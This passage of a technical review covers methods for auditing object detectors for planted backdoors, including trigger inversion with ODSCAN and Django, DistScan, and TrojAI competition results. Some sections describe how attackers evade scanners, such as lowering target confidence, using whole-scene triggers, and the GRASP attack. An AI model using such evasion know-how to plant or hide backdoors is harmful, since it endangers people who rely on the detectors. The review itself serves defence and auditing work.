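### A known trigger in the wrong form

Some of the TrojAI triggers work only under certain conditions, so knowing what the trigger looks like may not be enough. A polygon may need a particular colour or texture, or may have to sit on a particular part of the object. A red square may activate the backdoor when a red triangle doesn't. An auditor who puts the right pattern in the wrong place could test such a model on thousands of images without activating the backdoor.

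Shahzad and colleagues used the same patch, position and relative size in training and testing, so their results don't show how much an auditor could change these and still see the boxes shrink. A sensible auditor would try several sizes and positions before trusting a negative result, and would test more than one class, since an attacker could apply the same shrinking rule to pedestrians.

A pasted trigger may also behave differently from a printed one. *BadDet+* trained detectors on traffic signs with digital triggers, then tested them on more digital triggers and on photographs of signs with physical triggers. With an FCOS detector, the paper's own disappearance attack worked on 94% of objects in the digital test and 60% in the photographs. The older attack that sets boxes to zero size fell from 62% to 15%. An auditor who wants to know whether a backdoor exists should therefore start with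 pasted triggers, which give the stronger signal, but will need photographs of physical triggers to estimate the danger on a real road.

None of this is possible without a trigger to try, and an auditor seldom has one.

### Enlarged boxes as a watermark

The person who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, and *Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2024) uses this to identify stolen detectors. Its backdoor changed the size of boxes eight months before ShrinkBox did, though ShrinkBox may be the first to do so as an attack.

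The method is for a company that lets customers send images to its detector and returns the predicted boxes. A thief can send in many images and train a copy of the detector on the answers. The company can plant a backdoor in the copy only by changing its answers, because the thief already has the original images and adding patches to them wouldn't work. It also can't change the answers much without annoying honest customers.

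Koda and Morikawa therefore use a type of object as the trigger. They group the objects in the company's training data by appearance and choose one compact group, which in one experiment consisted mostly of small cars. Whenever a customer's image contains an object of this type, the company returns a slightly enlarged box with the same centre and class. A copy trained on these answers learns to draw larger boxes around small cars.

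To check a suspect detector, the company runs both the suspect and its own detector on the same images and pairs up boxes that have the same class and overlap enough. For each pair, it divides the area of the suspect detector's box by the area of its own. It then averages this ratio over the trigger objects and divides the result by the average for all other objects, which corrects for a detector that draws all its boxes too large. An unrelated detector scores around 1. A copy that has fully learned to enlarge the boxes of trigger objects by 5% in both width and height scores 1.05², or about 1.10.

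For each setting, Koda and Morikawa trained 30 copies with the watermark and 30 independent detectors. On PASCAL VOC, enlarging about 2% of the boxes by 5% was enough to separate the two groups perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1. A box enlarged by 5% has an IoU of 0.91 with the original, so it passes nine of the ten mAP thresholds. When they enlarged only 1% of the boxes, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.43, slightly worse than chance. They think the trigger objects in that case were too blurry to share recognisable features.

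The method worked less well on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians, where it needed a 20% enlargement of 5% of the boxes to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.999. Detectors trained on unaltered labels already reached 0.87 at that ratio, because they happened to draw slightly larger boxes around the chosen objects. An auditor who looks for a small change in size could therefore mistake a clean detector for a poisoned one, and can guard against this by testing clean detectors of the same design.

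These copies had learned the watermark only weakly. A 20% enlargement in each direction should make the area 1.44 times as large, but the median ratio for trigger objects was 1.09, compared with 1.06 for copies without the watermark. If Koda and Morikawa had counted a box as enlarged only when it was at least halfway to the target, the equivalent of ShrinkBox's X = 0.5 for shrinking, they would have counted few boxes. They could still tell the models apart by averaging over many objects. An auditor looking for a weak size-only backdoor should likewise compare average heights with and without the trigger, and not rely only on a success rate.

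Fine-tuning on a small set of correctly annotated images, or deleting the smallest weights, generally left the watermark in place unless the detector also became much less accurate. A thief who could find and discard 80% of the enlarged boxes did better, reducing the ROC-AUC from 1 to 0.62 on a traffic-sign dataset with 20% enlargement. Koda and Morikawa consider such a precise filter very hard to build without knowing which objects act as the trigger.

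*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies backdoor watermarks to models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Its method, GuardVLA, hides a secret pattern in the training images and does not change box sizes. GuardVLA trains its ownership check using two additional models, one without the watermark and a "noise model" that helps ensure the check responds only to the owner's pattern.

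## Reconstructing an unknown trigger from the model

An auditor who has no trigger to test can use the model to search for one. Trigger inversion starts with a meaningless patch and adjusts it step by step until the model misbehaves on most of the images that contain it. If a small patch does this reliably, the model may have a backdoor, although some patches also make clean models misbehave. The auditor can then use the patch in a paired test.

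### The smallest patch that works

Trigger inversion comes from research on image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. Neural Cleanse, an influential early method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean classifier label pictures of dogs as "cat", an optimiser usually has to change a large part of each picture, but it only has to change a small patch if the classifier has a backdoor with "cat" as its target.

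Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, write the search as

minimise: average of L(f(x′), c) + β‖m‖₁, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

x is a clean image of the victim class, p is the patch's pattern, and m is a mask that sets how strongly, from 0 to 1, the pattern covers each pixel. L is small when the model f gives the target class c a high probability. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which roughly measures the patch's area, and β sets how heavily the search penalises large patches.

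At each step, the optimiser uses the model's weights to calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would alter the total. It then adjusts all the pixels to lower the total. The auditor doesn't know the victim or target class, so the search must cover every pair of classes. COCO's 80 classes make 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs. If any pair yields an effective patch that is exceptionally small, the auditor suspects a backdoor.

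### Why detectors are harder to search

Shen and colleagues first adapted Neural Cleanse to detectors by searching for a patch that changes the class of every candidate box near an object. This method classified only 58% of TrojAI's detectors correctly.

Filtering is one reason a trigger is hard to reconstruct from a detector. The confidence filter and non-maximum suppression (NMS) either keep a box or drop it, so a slight change to the patch usually doesn't change which boxes are kept. The optimiser then has no information about how to adjust the patch. Inversion methods for detectors therefore work on the raw candidate boxes, before filtering.

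But a detector produces thousands of raw candidate boxes, and a backdoor affects few of them. In one TrojAI model with a misclassification trigger, Shen and colleagues found 84 candidate boxes around the victim object, and the true trigger noticeably raised the probability of the target class in only 10. Suppose that probability starts at one in ten billion in all 84 boxes and the trigger raises it to 0.9 in those 10. The average loss then falls only from 23.0 to 20.3, even though the attack has succeeded, because one confident box is enough for the detector to report the wrong class.

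Attacks that make objects disappear cause the opposite problem. In another model, about 85% of the candidates around the object counted as background without any trigger, so the average loss was low from the start. Shen and colleagues show a search in which the loss was below 0.1 but the patch had not made any objects disappear.

The auditor also has to guess where to put the trigger and, if the backdoor adds or moves a box, where the new box will be. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about 2 billion possible rectangles. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier inversion methods averaged 50 hours per model, whereas TrojAI allowed 10 minutes.

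Some backdoors also respond only to a very precise trigger, so a rough reconstruction doesn't activate them. In one TrojAI model, the trigger was a grey triangle. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the target class and the triangle's position and size, but it still produced a patch that looked different from the triangle and rarely activated the backdoor.

### Patches that fool clean detectors

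The model may be clean even when the search finds a patch that works. An optimiser can find "adversarial patches", which exploit weaknesses a model picked up in ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues found that many such patches succeed more than half the time. In one of their examples, a patch made the model mistake one kind of traffic sign for another in 60% of cases. The two signs looked alike, and the patch covered part of what distinguished them.

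When a backdoor requires a precise trigger, the reconstructed trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time, so a success rate of 60% can't by itself distinguish a reconstructed trigger from some other pattern.

Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI. The programme's test team tried to make its models resistant to adversarial patches so that planted triggers would stand out more. This makes the competition a fairer test of scanners, but a model from an unknown source may not have been trained this way.

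Ex-Ray, a method for image classifiers from the programme, compares the features that a patch changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch turns horses into zebras by adding something like stripes, Ex-Ray would treat the patch as natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. ODSCAN uses a simpler check based on the detector's confidence.

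### How ODSCAN searches

ODSCAN, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, treats every attack as a version of the same event. When the trigger is in view, the detector stops reporting the victim object correctly and may report something else instead:

(b, v) ∉ D(x′) and (F(b, t), c) ∈ D(x′)

D(x′) is the list of boxes that the detector reports for the triggered image. The list must not include the victim's true box b with its class v, but it must include a box with the target class c. The rule F gives the position and size of this target box, based on b and the trigger's box t.

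| Attack | Victim class | Target class | Target box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Horse | Bear | The horse's box |
| Disappearance | Horse | Background | None reported |
| False object at the trigger | Background | Horse | The trigger's box |
| Moved box (localisation) | Horse | Horse | The horse's box, shifted |

The table counts "background" as a class, which covers every place where the detector reports nothing. Moving a box therefore amounts to two changes of class. The candidate at the old position becomes background, and a candidate at the new position changes from background to "horse". This lets ODSCAN look for changes of class instead of searching through billions of rectangles. In theory, F could also shrink a box, though Cheng and colleagues did not test such an attack.

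This only works if the detector already has a candidate near where the new box will appear. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 random areas of an image with an SSD model, and most had a candidate with an IoU above 0.5.

**Choosing the classes.** ODSCAN begins by pasting random patches on or near objects of each class. For each other class, it averages the probability that the detector assigns across candidate boxes that overlap an object with an IoU of at least 0.5. It keeps the five victim-target pairs with the highest averages. The idea is that poisoned training makes a small patch enough to change the victim class into the target class, so even a random patch may shift the prediction partly toward the target. In a TrojAI model whose trigger turned horses into bears, "bear" had the highest average probability after "horse" itself. The top five pairs included the right one for 35 of 36 backdoored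 models.

**Warming up.** For each pair, ODSCAN places a patch on or near the victim object and optimises it with the loss

Σ B(bᵢ) · L(lᵢ, c)

The sum runs over all candidates, where bᵢ is candidate i's box and lᵢ is its set of class probabilities. B is 1 if the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the victim's box, and −1 otherwise. The search therefore pushes candidates near the object towards the target class and the others away from it. If the victim class is background, B is 1 for boxes with an IoU below 0.5 and −1 for the rest.

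**Selecting boxes.** The warm-up rarely finds a working trigger, but it shows which candidates are starting to give way. After about 20 rounds, ODSCAN multiplies each candidate's loss by its current probability for the target class:

Σ B(bᵢ) · lᵢ[c] · L(lᵢ, c)

Take one candidate with a target probability of 0.2 and another with 0.001. In the warm-up, the strength with which each pulls on its own score for the target class is proportional to 1 − l, or 0.8 and 0.999, so the hopeless candidate pulls slightly harder. With the new weight, the strength is proportional to l(1 − l), or 0.16 and 0.001, so the promising candidate pulls 160 times as hard. (This assumes that the optimiser treats the weight as fixed at each step. Otherwise it could lower the loss for an unlikely candidate by making it even less likely.)

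**Keeping the patch simple.** ODSCAN optimises the patch's pattern inside a small square, usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image. It also optimises eight numbers that define four straight lines, one cutting across each corner of the square. Only the area inside all four lines belongs to the patch, which allows triangles, rectangles and many other polygons. A hard edge would block the optimiser in the same way as NMS, so ODSCAN uses a steep but smooth one:

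H(v) = tanh(γv)/2 + 0.5

Here v indicates which side of the line a pixel is on and how far away it is, and γ sets how steep the edge is. With γ = 10, H is 0.88 at v = 0.1 and 0.12 at v = −0.1. Multiplying the values for the four lines gives a mask close to 1 inside the polygon and close to 0 outside.

ODSCAN reports a backdoor if at least one patch has an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 0.6 and the detector's confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. Cheng and colleagues chose these thresholds using TrojAI's training models, where the best patches had an average ASR of about 0.85 on backdoored models and 0.42 on clean ones. In a comparison of five patches of each kind, average confidence was over 0.95 for reconstructed triggers and 0.8 for adversarial patches on clean models. The adversarial patches' average equals the threshold, so the confidence test alone would not have excluded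 all of them.

### How Django differs

Django came a year earlier, from largely the same team. It also tries to focus on the candidates that a backdoor can affect, but it uses a bell curve to weight them. The loss for each candidate is

−IoU(b, b\*) · φ(l^γ; μ, σ) · log l

where b is the candidate's box, b\* is the object's true box, l is the probability of the target class, γ is a fixed exponent, and φ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. At the start, μ is 0.1 and σ is 2. This makes the curve almost flat between 0 and 1, so all candidates with the same overlap get nearly the same weight. The optimiser adjusts μ and σ along with the patch. As the curve narrows and moves to the right, the candidates that are close to changing class get the most weight. Those that have already changed get less, because improving them further would not help the attack. ODSCAN's weight,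 by contrast, keeps rising with the probability.

Django chooses its class pairs using clean images, without random patches. It keeps a pair if the target class often appears among a candidate's five most likely classes. On COCO, this reduced the 6,320 pairs to about 93. Django's patches don't have to be polygons. Shen and colleagues designed it for misclassification and disappearance attacks, but they also tested it on two other kinds. Its ROC-AUC was 0.8 on attacks that add false objects and 0.9 on attacks triggered by a combination of ordinary objects.

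Django's main test used 168 TrojAI detectors, 100 clean and 68 backdoored. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.875 to 1.0 across six combinations of dataset and detector type. ODSCAN's ranged from 0.844 to 1.0 on the same combinations, with a wider mix of attacks. The two papers don't compare the methods directly, so there is little evidence that ODSCAN is more accurate on the attacks that both cover. ODSCAN's main advantages are that it also handles moved boxes and is faster. On SSD models trained on COCO, Django took about 25 minutes per model and ODSCAN about 4.

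### Results in the TrojAI competition

TrojAI held two rounds on object detection, Rounds 10 and 13. Half of NIST's training models for Round 10 had a backdoor. The attacks in Round 13 were more varied. Some triggers affected only the object they were on, while others affected every object of a class. The scores below are for the hidden test models.

| | Round 10 (2022) | Round 13 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
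| Images | COCO photographs | Artificial traffic signs in street scenes, and aerial photographs |
| Detectors | SSD, Faster R-CNN | SSD, Faster R-CNN, DETR |
| Attacks | Misclassification, disappearance | The same two, false objects and moved boxes |
| ODSCAN's ROC-AUC | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Best other entry's ROC-AUC | 0.963 | 0.763 |

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the winner of Round 10 had combined trigger inversion with weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues say it was a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group. ODSCAN was well ahead in Round 13, where the models were more varied.

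Cheng and colleagues also tested ODSCAN on 265 models they knew to be backdoored or clean. It found 123 of the 129 backdoored models (95.35%) and raised false alarms on 8 of the 136 clean ones (5.88%). Neural Cleanse, even with its best threshold, found about 35% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 20% of the clean ones. ODSCAN did worst on SSD models trained on artificial signs, where it raised false alarms on 3 of 16 clean models.

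These rates are probably a little flattering, because Cheng and colleagues seem to have tested ODSCAN on the same models that they used to set its thresholds. The numbers of models tested, 144 and 121, match Reese and colleagues' counts for the two training sets, although Cheng and colleagues give 185 as the number of training models in Round 13. The scores on NIST's hidden models don't have this problem.

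The results by type of attack were:

| Attack | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | 50 of 52 |
| Disappearance | 44 of 47 |
| False object at the trigger | 14 of 16 |
| Moved box | 15 of 15 |

The perfect score for moved boxes, which shift by their own full size, supports treating a move as two changes of class. But 15 models is a small sample, and a scanner that finds 82% of such backdoors would still find all 15 about one time in twenty. The paper's supplement also describes a moved-box model that ODSCAN missed because the trigger had to cover the whole sign to work well. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different runs.

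ODSCAN took between 3 and 13 minutes per model, depending on the dataset and type of detector. Neural Cleanse took about 51 hours on average. To see where the improvement came from, Cheng and colleagues removed one part of ODSCAN at a time and tested each version on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models:

| Version | Backdoored models found | False alarms | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ODSCAN | 11 | 1 | 449 |
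| No preselection of class pairs | 11 | 2 | 8,565 |
| No polygon shapes | 6 | 1 | 463 |
| No box selection | 9 | 1 | 510 |
| Decision based on ASR alone | 12 | 4 | 444 |

The preselection mainly saves time, while the polygons affect accuracy most. The confidence test removed three false alarms but also made ODSCAN miss a backdoor.

The size of the search area mattered even more than the polygons. ODSCAN found 11 of the 12 backdoored models with a search square 6% as wide as the image, 5 with a square 12% as wide, and 3 with a square 25% as wide. The triggers were usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image, so choosing the best setting required knowing roughly how large they were.

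Cheng and colleagues also trained 20 detectors on KITTI, the driving dataset used for ShrinkBox. Half were clean, and the other half had been trained with a trigger that made them label pedestrians as cars. ODSCAN classified 95% of the 20 models correctly.

### Avoiding the search

An attacker who knows how ODSCAN works can try to stay below its thresholds. Cheng and colleagues trained three backdoored models to report the target class with confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.51. With the real trigger, their confidences were 0.85, 0.68 and 0.61. ODSCAN reconstructed triggers that worked every time, with confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. Cheng and colleagues count this as a success because the confidence on a clean model was only 0.002. But all three reconstructed triggers produced confidences below ODSCAN's threshold of 0.8, so the published rule would pass these models as clean. An auditor could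 lower the threshold, but this could cause more false alarms from adversarial patches. In a test with the same three target confidences, Django detected the backdoors trained for 0.8 and 0.6 but missed the one trained for 0.51.

Unusual triggers can also evade reconstruction. When Cheng and colleagues spread a random pattern over the whole image, ODSCAN's best patch worked only 10% of the time. When they removed the polygon restriction, it worked every time. They consider such triggers unlikely in practice, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily change a whole scene.

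Reese and colleagues describe a more general attack called GRASP. Gradient-based search works partly because many backdoors also respond to near-copies of the trigger, so an optimiser can approach the trigger gradually. GRASP makes this harder by changing how the model responds to near-copies.

### A retest that found nothing

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues compared ODSCAN with DistScan, their own method based on class frequencies. They used three attacks that affect the whole scene: the global misclassification attack from *BadDet*, one that makes every object disappear (Blinding), and one that fills the image with false objects (Sponge). They trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors on COCO and PASCAL VOC, with 18 backdoored models for each combination.

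ODSCAN flagged none of the 216 backdoored models and none of the 72 clean ones, so its accuracy was 50% in all 12 settings.

The result was very different in Cheng and colleagues' own test of global misclassification. They trained 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each of three detector types, and ODSCAN's accuracy was 100% on SSD and Faster R-CNN and 95% on YOLOv3. Both groups used Faster R-CNN, so the type of detector can't be the whole explanation. But the groups used different images, and Cheng and colleagues' were TrojAI's artificial traffic signs.

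One of several explanations Wang and colleagues offer is that ODSCAN looks for a specific victim class and target class, while these attacks lack one or the other. This is plausible for Sponge, which produces false objects of many classes. It is less convincing for global misclassification, which turns every other class into a single target class. ODSCAN needs to find only one pair of victim and target class, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the attack no harder to detect than ordinary misclassification. Blinding also creates many such pairs, since it turns every class into background.

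Wang and colleagues also say that ODSCAN searches only for patches of a single colour and can't reconstruct a pattern such as a chessboard. That doesn't match the published method, which optimises the whole pattern. Cheng and colleagues show recognisable reconstructions of a hollow circle and a traffic sign, although they gave ODSCAN the correct target class in those tests. Wang and colleagues may have used a version of the code with a narrower search than the published method.

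Trigger size is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues varied the size, pattern and position of their triggers but kept ODSCAN's published settings. Cheng and colleagues' own results show how badly ODSCAN can do when its search area doesn't suit the trigger. Increasing the optimisation steps from 30 to 100 didn't help, as one would expect if ODSCAN was searching for the wrong kind of patch. Still, size alone would explain all 216 failures only if none of the triggers suited ODSCAN's settings.

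A further test suggests that the problem isn't limited to attacks on whole scenes. Wang and colleagues added the other three *BadDet* attacks and two more types of detector, for 18 new settings, all on PASCAL VOC. ODSCAN's average ROC-AUC was 0.58. Twelve of the 18 settings must have used the added attacks, which are the kinds ODSCAN was built to find. If it averaged 0.5 on the other six, it averaged only about 0.62 on these 12.

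Each group had an interest in its own result. NIST's hidden test is the most independent evidence, and it shows that ODSCAN can find backdoors in unseen models. But the teams had training models with the same kinds of triggers, which let them choose suitable settings in advance. An auditor who receives a detector from a stranger has no such models, so a clean result from ODSCAN is weak evidence unless the auditor has reason to expect a trigger of a size and shape that ODSCAN can find.

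The disagreement over global misclassification should be fairly easy to resolve. Someone could train Faster R-CNN models on COCO with a plain polygon trigger 6% as wide as the image, check that ODSCAN finds the backdoor, and then change the size, pattern and position one at a time.

### Newer methods

No newer inversion method for object detectors seems to have replaced ODSCAN in 2025 or 2026, and it was still the method Wang and colleagues chose for their comparison.

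*DeBackdoor* (2025) presents a trigger search for an auditor who has little data and can run a model but can't see its weights. The search uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate trigger, keeps those that improve it, and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse to avoid getting stuck. The paper reports tests on eight attacks, five model architectures and five datasets, but its conclusions don't mention object detectors, so it should not be counted as a method for them.

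The approach might still be worth adapting. Simulated annealing doesn't need gradients, so NMS wouldn't stop an auditor from running it on a detector's final boxes. The search would need a score that rises gradually as a patch gets closer to working, such as the average drop in confidence for the victim class. It would also have to run the detector many times for each pair of classes, without the raw candidates that Django and ODSCAN use to narrow the search.

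## Looking for traces of a backdoor on clean images

Trigger inversion can fail because the auditor searched for a patch of the wrong size or shape. Other tests avoid this problem by not searching for the trigger. They assume that poisoned training slightly changes how a detector handles all images, because the same weights process triggered and ordinary ones. The changes may be too small to affect the accuracy score but still show up in the raw predictions on clean images, in how well the detector's parts agree with each other, or in the weights.

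Suppose people make up 10% of the annotated objects in a dataset, and an attacker relabels every object in 10% of the images as "person". If all the images have similar numbers of objects, the share of "person" labels rises to 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. The detector learns to apply the false labels when the trigger is present, so its confident predictions on clean images stay correct. But its least confident predictions, which the filters normally remove, may now be "person" more often.

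### Attacks on a whole scene

DistScan, the class-frequency test by Wang and colleagues, uses these weak guesses. They designed it for scene-level attacks, in which one trigger affects every object in view. They tested it on three such attacks: Blinding (every object disappears) and Sponge (false objects fill the image), both from *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), and global misclassification, from *BadDet*.

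The Detector Collapse attacks work wherever the trigger appears in the image, and they disrupt both the part of the detector that places boxes and the part that names objects. An attack that changes the output for a whole scene might leave larger traces than one that affects a single class.

In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the training process as well as the poisoned data. Backdoors that come from poisoned data alone might leave weaker traces.

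### Counting the raw predictions

DistScan works as follows:

1. Run the detector on clean images and collect its pre-NMS predictions.
2. Discard every prediction with a confidence below 0.0005, a hundredth of the usual cut-off.
3. Count the remaining predictions in each class over all the images, and divide by the total to get each class's share.
4. Calculate each class's share of the annotated objects in the training data.
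5. Measure how far apart the two sets of shares are, and flag the model if the distance exceeds a threshold τ.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p is a class's share of the predictions, q is its share of the training annotations, and each sum runs over all the classes. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when no class appears in both the predictions and the annotations. It stays finite even if the detector never predicts some class. Wang and colleagues also tried three other distance measures, which did worse.

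The table gives an invented example with three classes.

| | Car | Person | Bicycle | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training annotations | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Clean detector | 48% | 31% | 21% | 0.0003 |
| Backdoored detector | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0.030 |

For the backdoored detector, the midpoints m are 42.5%, 40% and 17.5%. The first sum is 0.0296 and the second is 0.0313, so the divergence, which is half their total, is about 0.030. This is roughly a hundred times the clean detector's divergence, and any threshold between the two values would separate the detectors.

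The direction of the shift may also help the auditor narrow the search for a trigger. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with a target class raised that class's share of the predictions, while disappearance attacks lowered the share of the class they attacked. Sponge and Blinding shifted many classes at once. If one class stands out, the auditor could start the search there. With COCO's 80 classes, fixing the target reduces the number of class pairs to search from 6,320 to 79.

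### Whole images or cropped objects

The auditor has to give the detector the kind of input that its classification part was trained on. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv5 learns to classify at thousands of positions across a full image, so DistScan gives it whole images. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, the second network classifies only the regions that the proposal network selects. Wang and colleagues imitate these regions by cutting single objects out of clean images and resizing them to the same size. They use 10 objects per class, which gives 200 crops for PASCAL VOC and 800 for COCO.

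The wrong choice of images can make the test much less accurate, and the better choice differed between the two detectors. On Faster R-CNN, DistScan's average accuracy was 68% with whole VOC images and 96% with crops. On YOLOv5, it was 100% with whole VOC images and 89% with crops.

It is slightly odd that the crops work, because they contain every class equally often, while some classes are far more common than others in COCO's training data. A clean detector that named every crop correctly and made no other guesses would therefore look suspicious. The test presumably works because the very weak guesses outnumber the correct answers and follow the training frequencies more closely.

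This would also explain why DistScan is so sensitive to the confidence cut-off. On Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced DistScan's accuracy from 95% to 68%. Wang and colleagues think that a higher cut-off discards genuine detections along with noise, but a genuine detection would rarely have a confidence below 0.001. With no cut-off, accuracy on Faster R-CNN was 50%, the same as guessing. Faster R-CNN scores every class for every region, so without a cut-off each class has the same count.

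YOLOv5 was much less sensitive to the cut-off. At the usual value of 0.05, DistScan's accuracy was 91% on VOC and 95% on COCO, compared with 71% and 79% for Faster R-CNN. An auditor who receives a two-stage detector with the usual confidence filter built in would therefore lose much of the signal.

### What DistScan found

The main test used the same 288 models, 216 backdoored and 72 clean, none of which ODSCAN had flagged. Wang and colleagues had varied both the trigger and the poisoning ratio, and had trained the clean models with different learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds.

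DistScan found 204 of the 216 backdoored models. Its mean accuracy over the 12 settings was 96.99%, and its ROC-AUC was at least 0.91 in each:

| Attack | Dataset | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | VOC | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sponge | COCO | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Blinding | VOC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blinding | COCO | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Global misclassification | VOC | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Global misclassification | COCO | 0.92 | 1.00 |

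The further test on VOC used 360 models, with the other three *BadDet* attacks and two more detectors (YOLOv8 and DETR). DistScan's mean ROC-AUC over the 18 settings was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

The lower average suggests that attacks on single objects leave fainter traces than scene-level attacks do. If DistScan averaged about 0.98 on the six settings with scene-level attacks, as it did earlier on VOC, then it averaged only about 0.81 on the other 12. At that level, the test would rank a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one about a fifth of the time.

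### Where the threshold comes from

The accuracy of 96.99% relies on a threshold that an auditor could not have chosen the same way, because Wang and colleagues set τ to whatever value gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. They also seem to have chosen τ separately for each attack. On COCO with YOLOv5, all three tests used the same 18 clean models, so a single threshold would have given the same number of false alarms each time, but DistScan raised one in the Blinding test and none in the other two.

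This probably inflates DistScan's reported accuracy only slightly. In 11 of the 12 settings, no clean model exceeded the threshold. Setting τ at the highest clean score would have given the same accuracy in those settings without using any backdoored models. Wang and colleagues also validated a way to calibrate τ using only clean models.

An auditor could copy this by training 18 clean detectors of the same design on the same kind of data and flagging any model that scores higher than all of them. If the suspect model is clean and came from the same training process, the chance that it scores highest of the 19 is 1 in 19, or about 5%. But training these detectors would remove one of DistScan's advantages, which is that the test itself requires no training. The false-alarm rate could also be higher for a real supplier's model. For example, some developers show the detector rare classes more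 often than they occur in the data, which would probably shift its predictions without any backdoor.

The confidence cut-off is a greater concern because Wang and colleagues chose 0.0005 after comparing five values on the same collection of models, and only that value worked well on Faster R-CNN with COCO. A fair test would fix the cut-off, the type of image and τ in advance, then apply them to models from another group.

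### Disagreement between two parts of a detector

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) presents module inconsistency analysis, which compares a two-stage detector's proposal network with its classification head, the part of the second network that names the objects. Zhang argues that a backdoor often affects mainly one of the two. If it affects the head, the proposal network will still mark a triggered pedestrian as an object, but the head will classify the region as background.

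For each region i, the method calculates

sᵢ = |rᵢ − pᵢ|

where rᵢ is the proposal network's score and pᵢ is the head's. If the proposal network gives a region 0.9 and the head gives it 0.85, the difference is 0.05. If a backdoor lowers the head's score to 0.1, the difference is 0.8. The method ignores negligible differences, averages the rest, and flags the model if the average exceeds a threshold, which Zhang set at 0.58.

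Zhang tested this on four two-stage detectors trained on COCO, using five random starting points for each clean and backdoored version. The attack, from Luo and colleagues, sets the boxes of triggered objects to zero size. The trigger was a white patch covering 1% of the box, and the poisoning ratio was 5%.

| Detector | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid | 0.49 | 0.63 |
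| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The threshold separates the averages in all four cases, but only narrowly. The average for the clean Faster R-CNN is only 0.03 below it and the average for the backdoored Double-Head R-CNN only 0.03 above, so individual models could easily fall on the wrong side.

The larger problem is that Zhang's algorithm takes triggered images as input, even though the stated aim is to judge a model from a small set of clean ones. An auditor who had triggered images could run the paired test instead. The scores are therefore poor evidence that the method works on clean images.

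Zhang also offers evidence that the backdoor is in one module. Resetting that module and fine-tuning the model on clean data raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images from 8.8 to 28.5, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 14.9. But each of the four repaired detectors has exactly the same six accuracy figures on clean and triggered images. A patch of the same relative size lowered the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' clean Faster R-CNN by 2.2 points, so the identical figures are hard to believe and may be a reporting error.

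### A ROC-AUC of zero

Wang and colleagues retested module inconsistency analysis on their Faster R-CNN models, in a setting where the auditor has no trigger. Its ROC-AUC was:

| Attack | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blinding | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Global misclassification | 0.91 | 0.40 |

The zeros do show a signal, because a test without one would score about 0.5. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, there are 324 ways to pair a clean model with a backdoored one. A ROC-AUC that rounds to 0.00 means that the clean model had the higher inconsistency score in at least 323 of these pairs. If the scores were random, the chance of this would be well below one in a billion, and it happened on both datasets.

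The method separated Sponge models from clean ones almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues say this is because Sponge corrupts both the proposal network and the head, which removes the disagreement between them. This can't be the full explanation, because the two parts disagree to some extent in clean models too, and they disagreed even less in the Sponge models. Perhaps a Sponge backdoor makes the head more likely to accept whatever the proposal network marks.

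Reversing the rule would give a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on Sponge, but only 0.21 on Blinding and 0.09 on global misclassification with VOC. An auditor who doesn't know the attack could instead flag models whose inconsistency is unusually high or low. This would need a set of clean models to establish the usual range, and it would still do poorly on global misclassification with COCO, where the ROC-AUC of 0.40 is close to chance whether or not the rule is reversed.

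### Learning from many example models

DistScan and module inconsistency analysis are based on theories about what a backdoor does. A meta-classifier instead learns the difference between clean and backdoored models from examples. The auditor collects or trains many models of both kinds, turns each into a list of numbers, and trains the meta-classifier, usually a much smaller model, to tell the two groups apart.

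Two early methods look for traces of a backdoor in a model's outputs. MNTD, by Xu and colleagues, trains example models with many randomly chosen triggers, then optimises a small set of input images together with a meta-classifier so that a model's outputs on those images reveal as much as possible about whether it has a backdoor. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), by Kolouri and colleagues, also learns a few artificial images, chosen to produce different outputs in clean and backdoored models. Neither method needs the trigger of the model under test. Both were designed for models that give one prediction per input, so an auditor would first have to find a way to summarise a detector's thousands of boxes.

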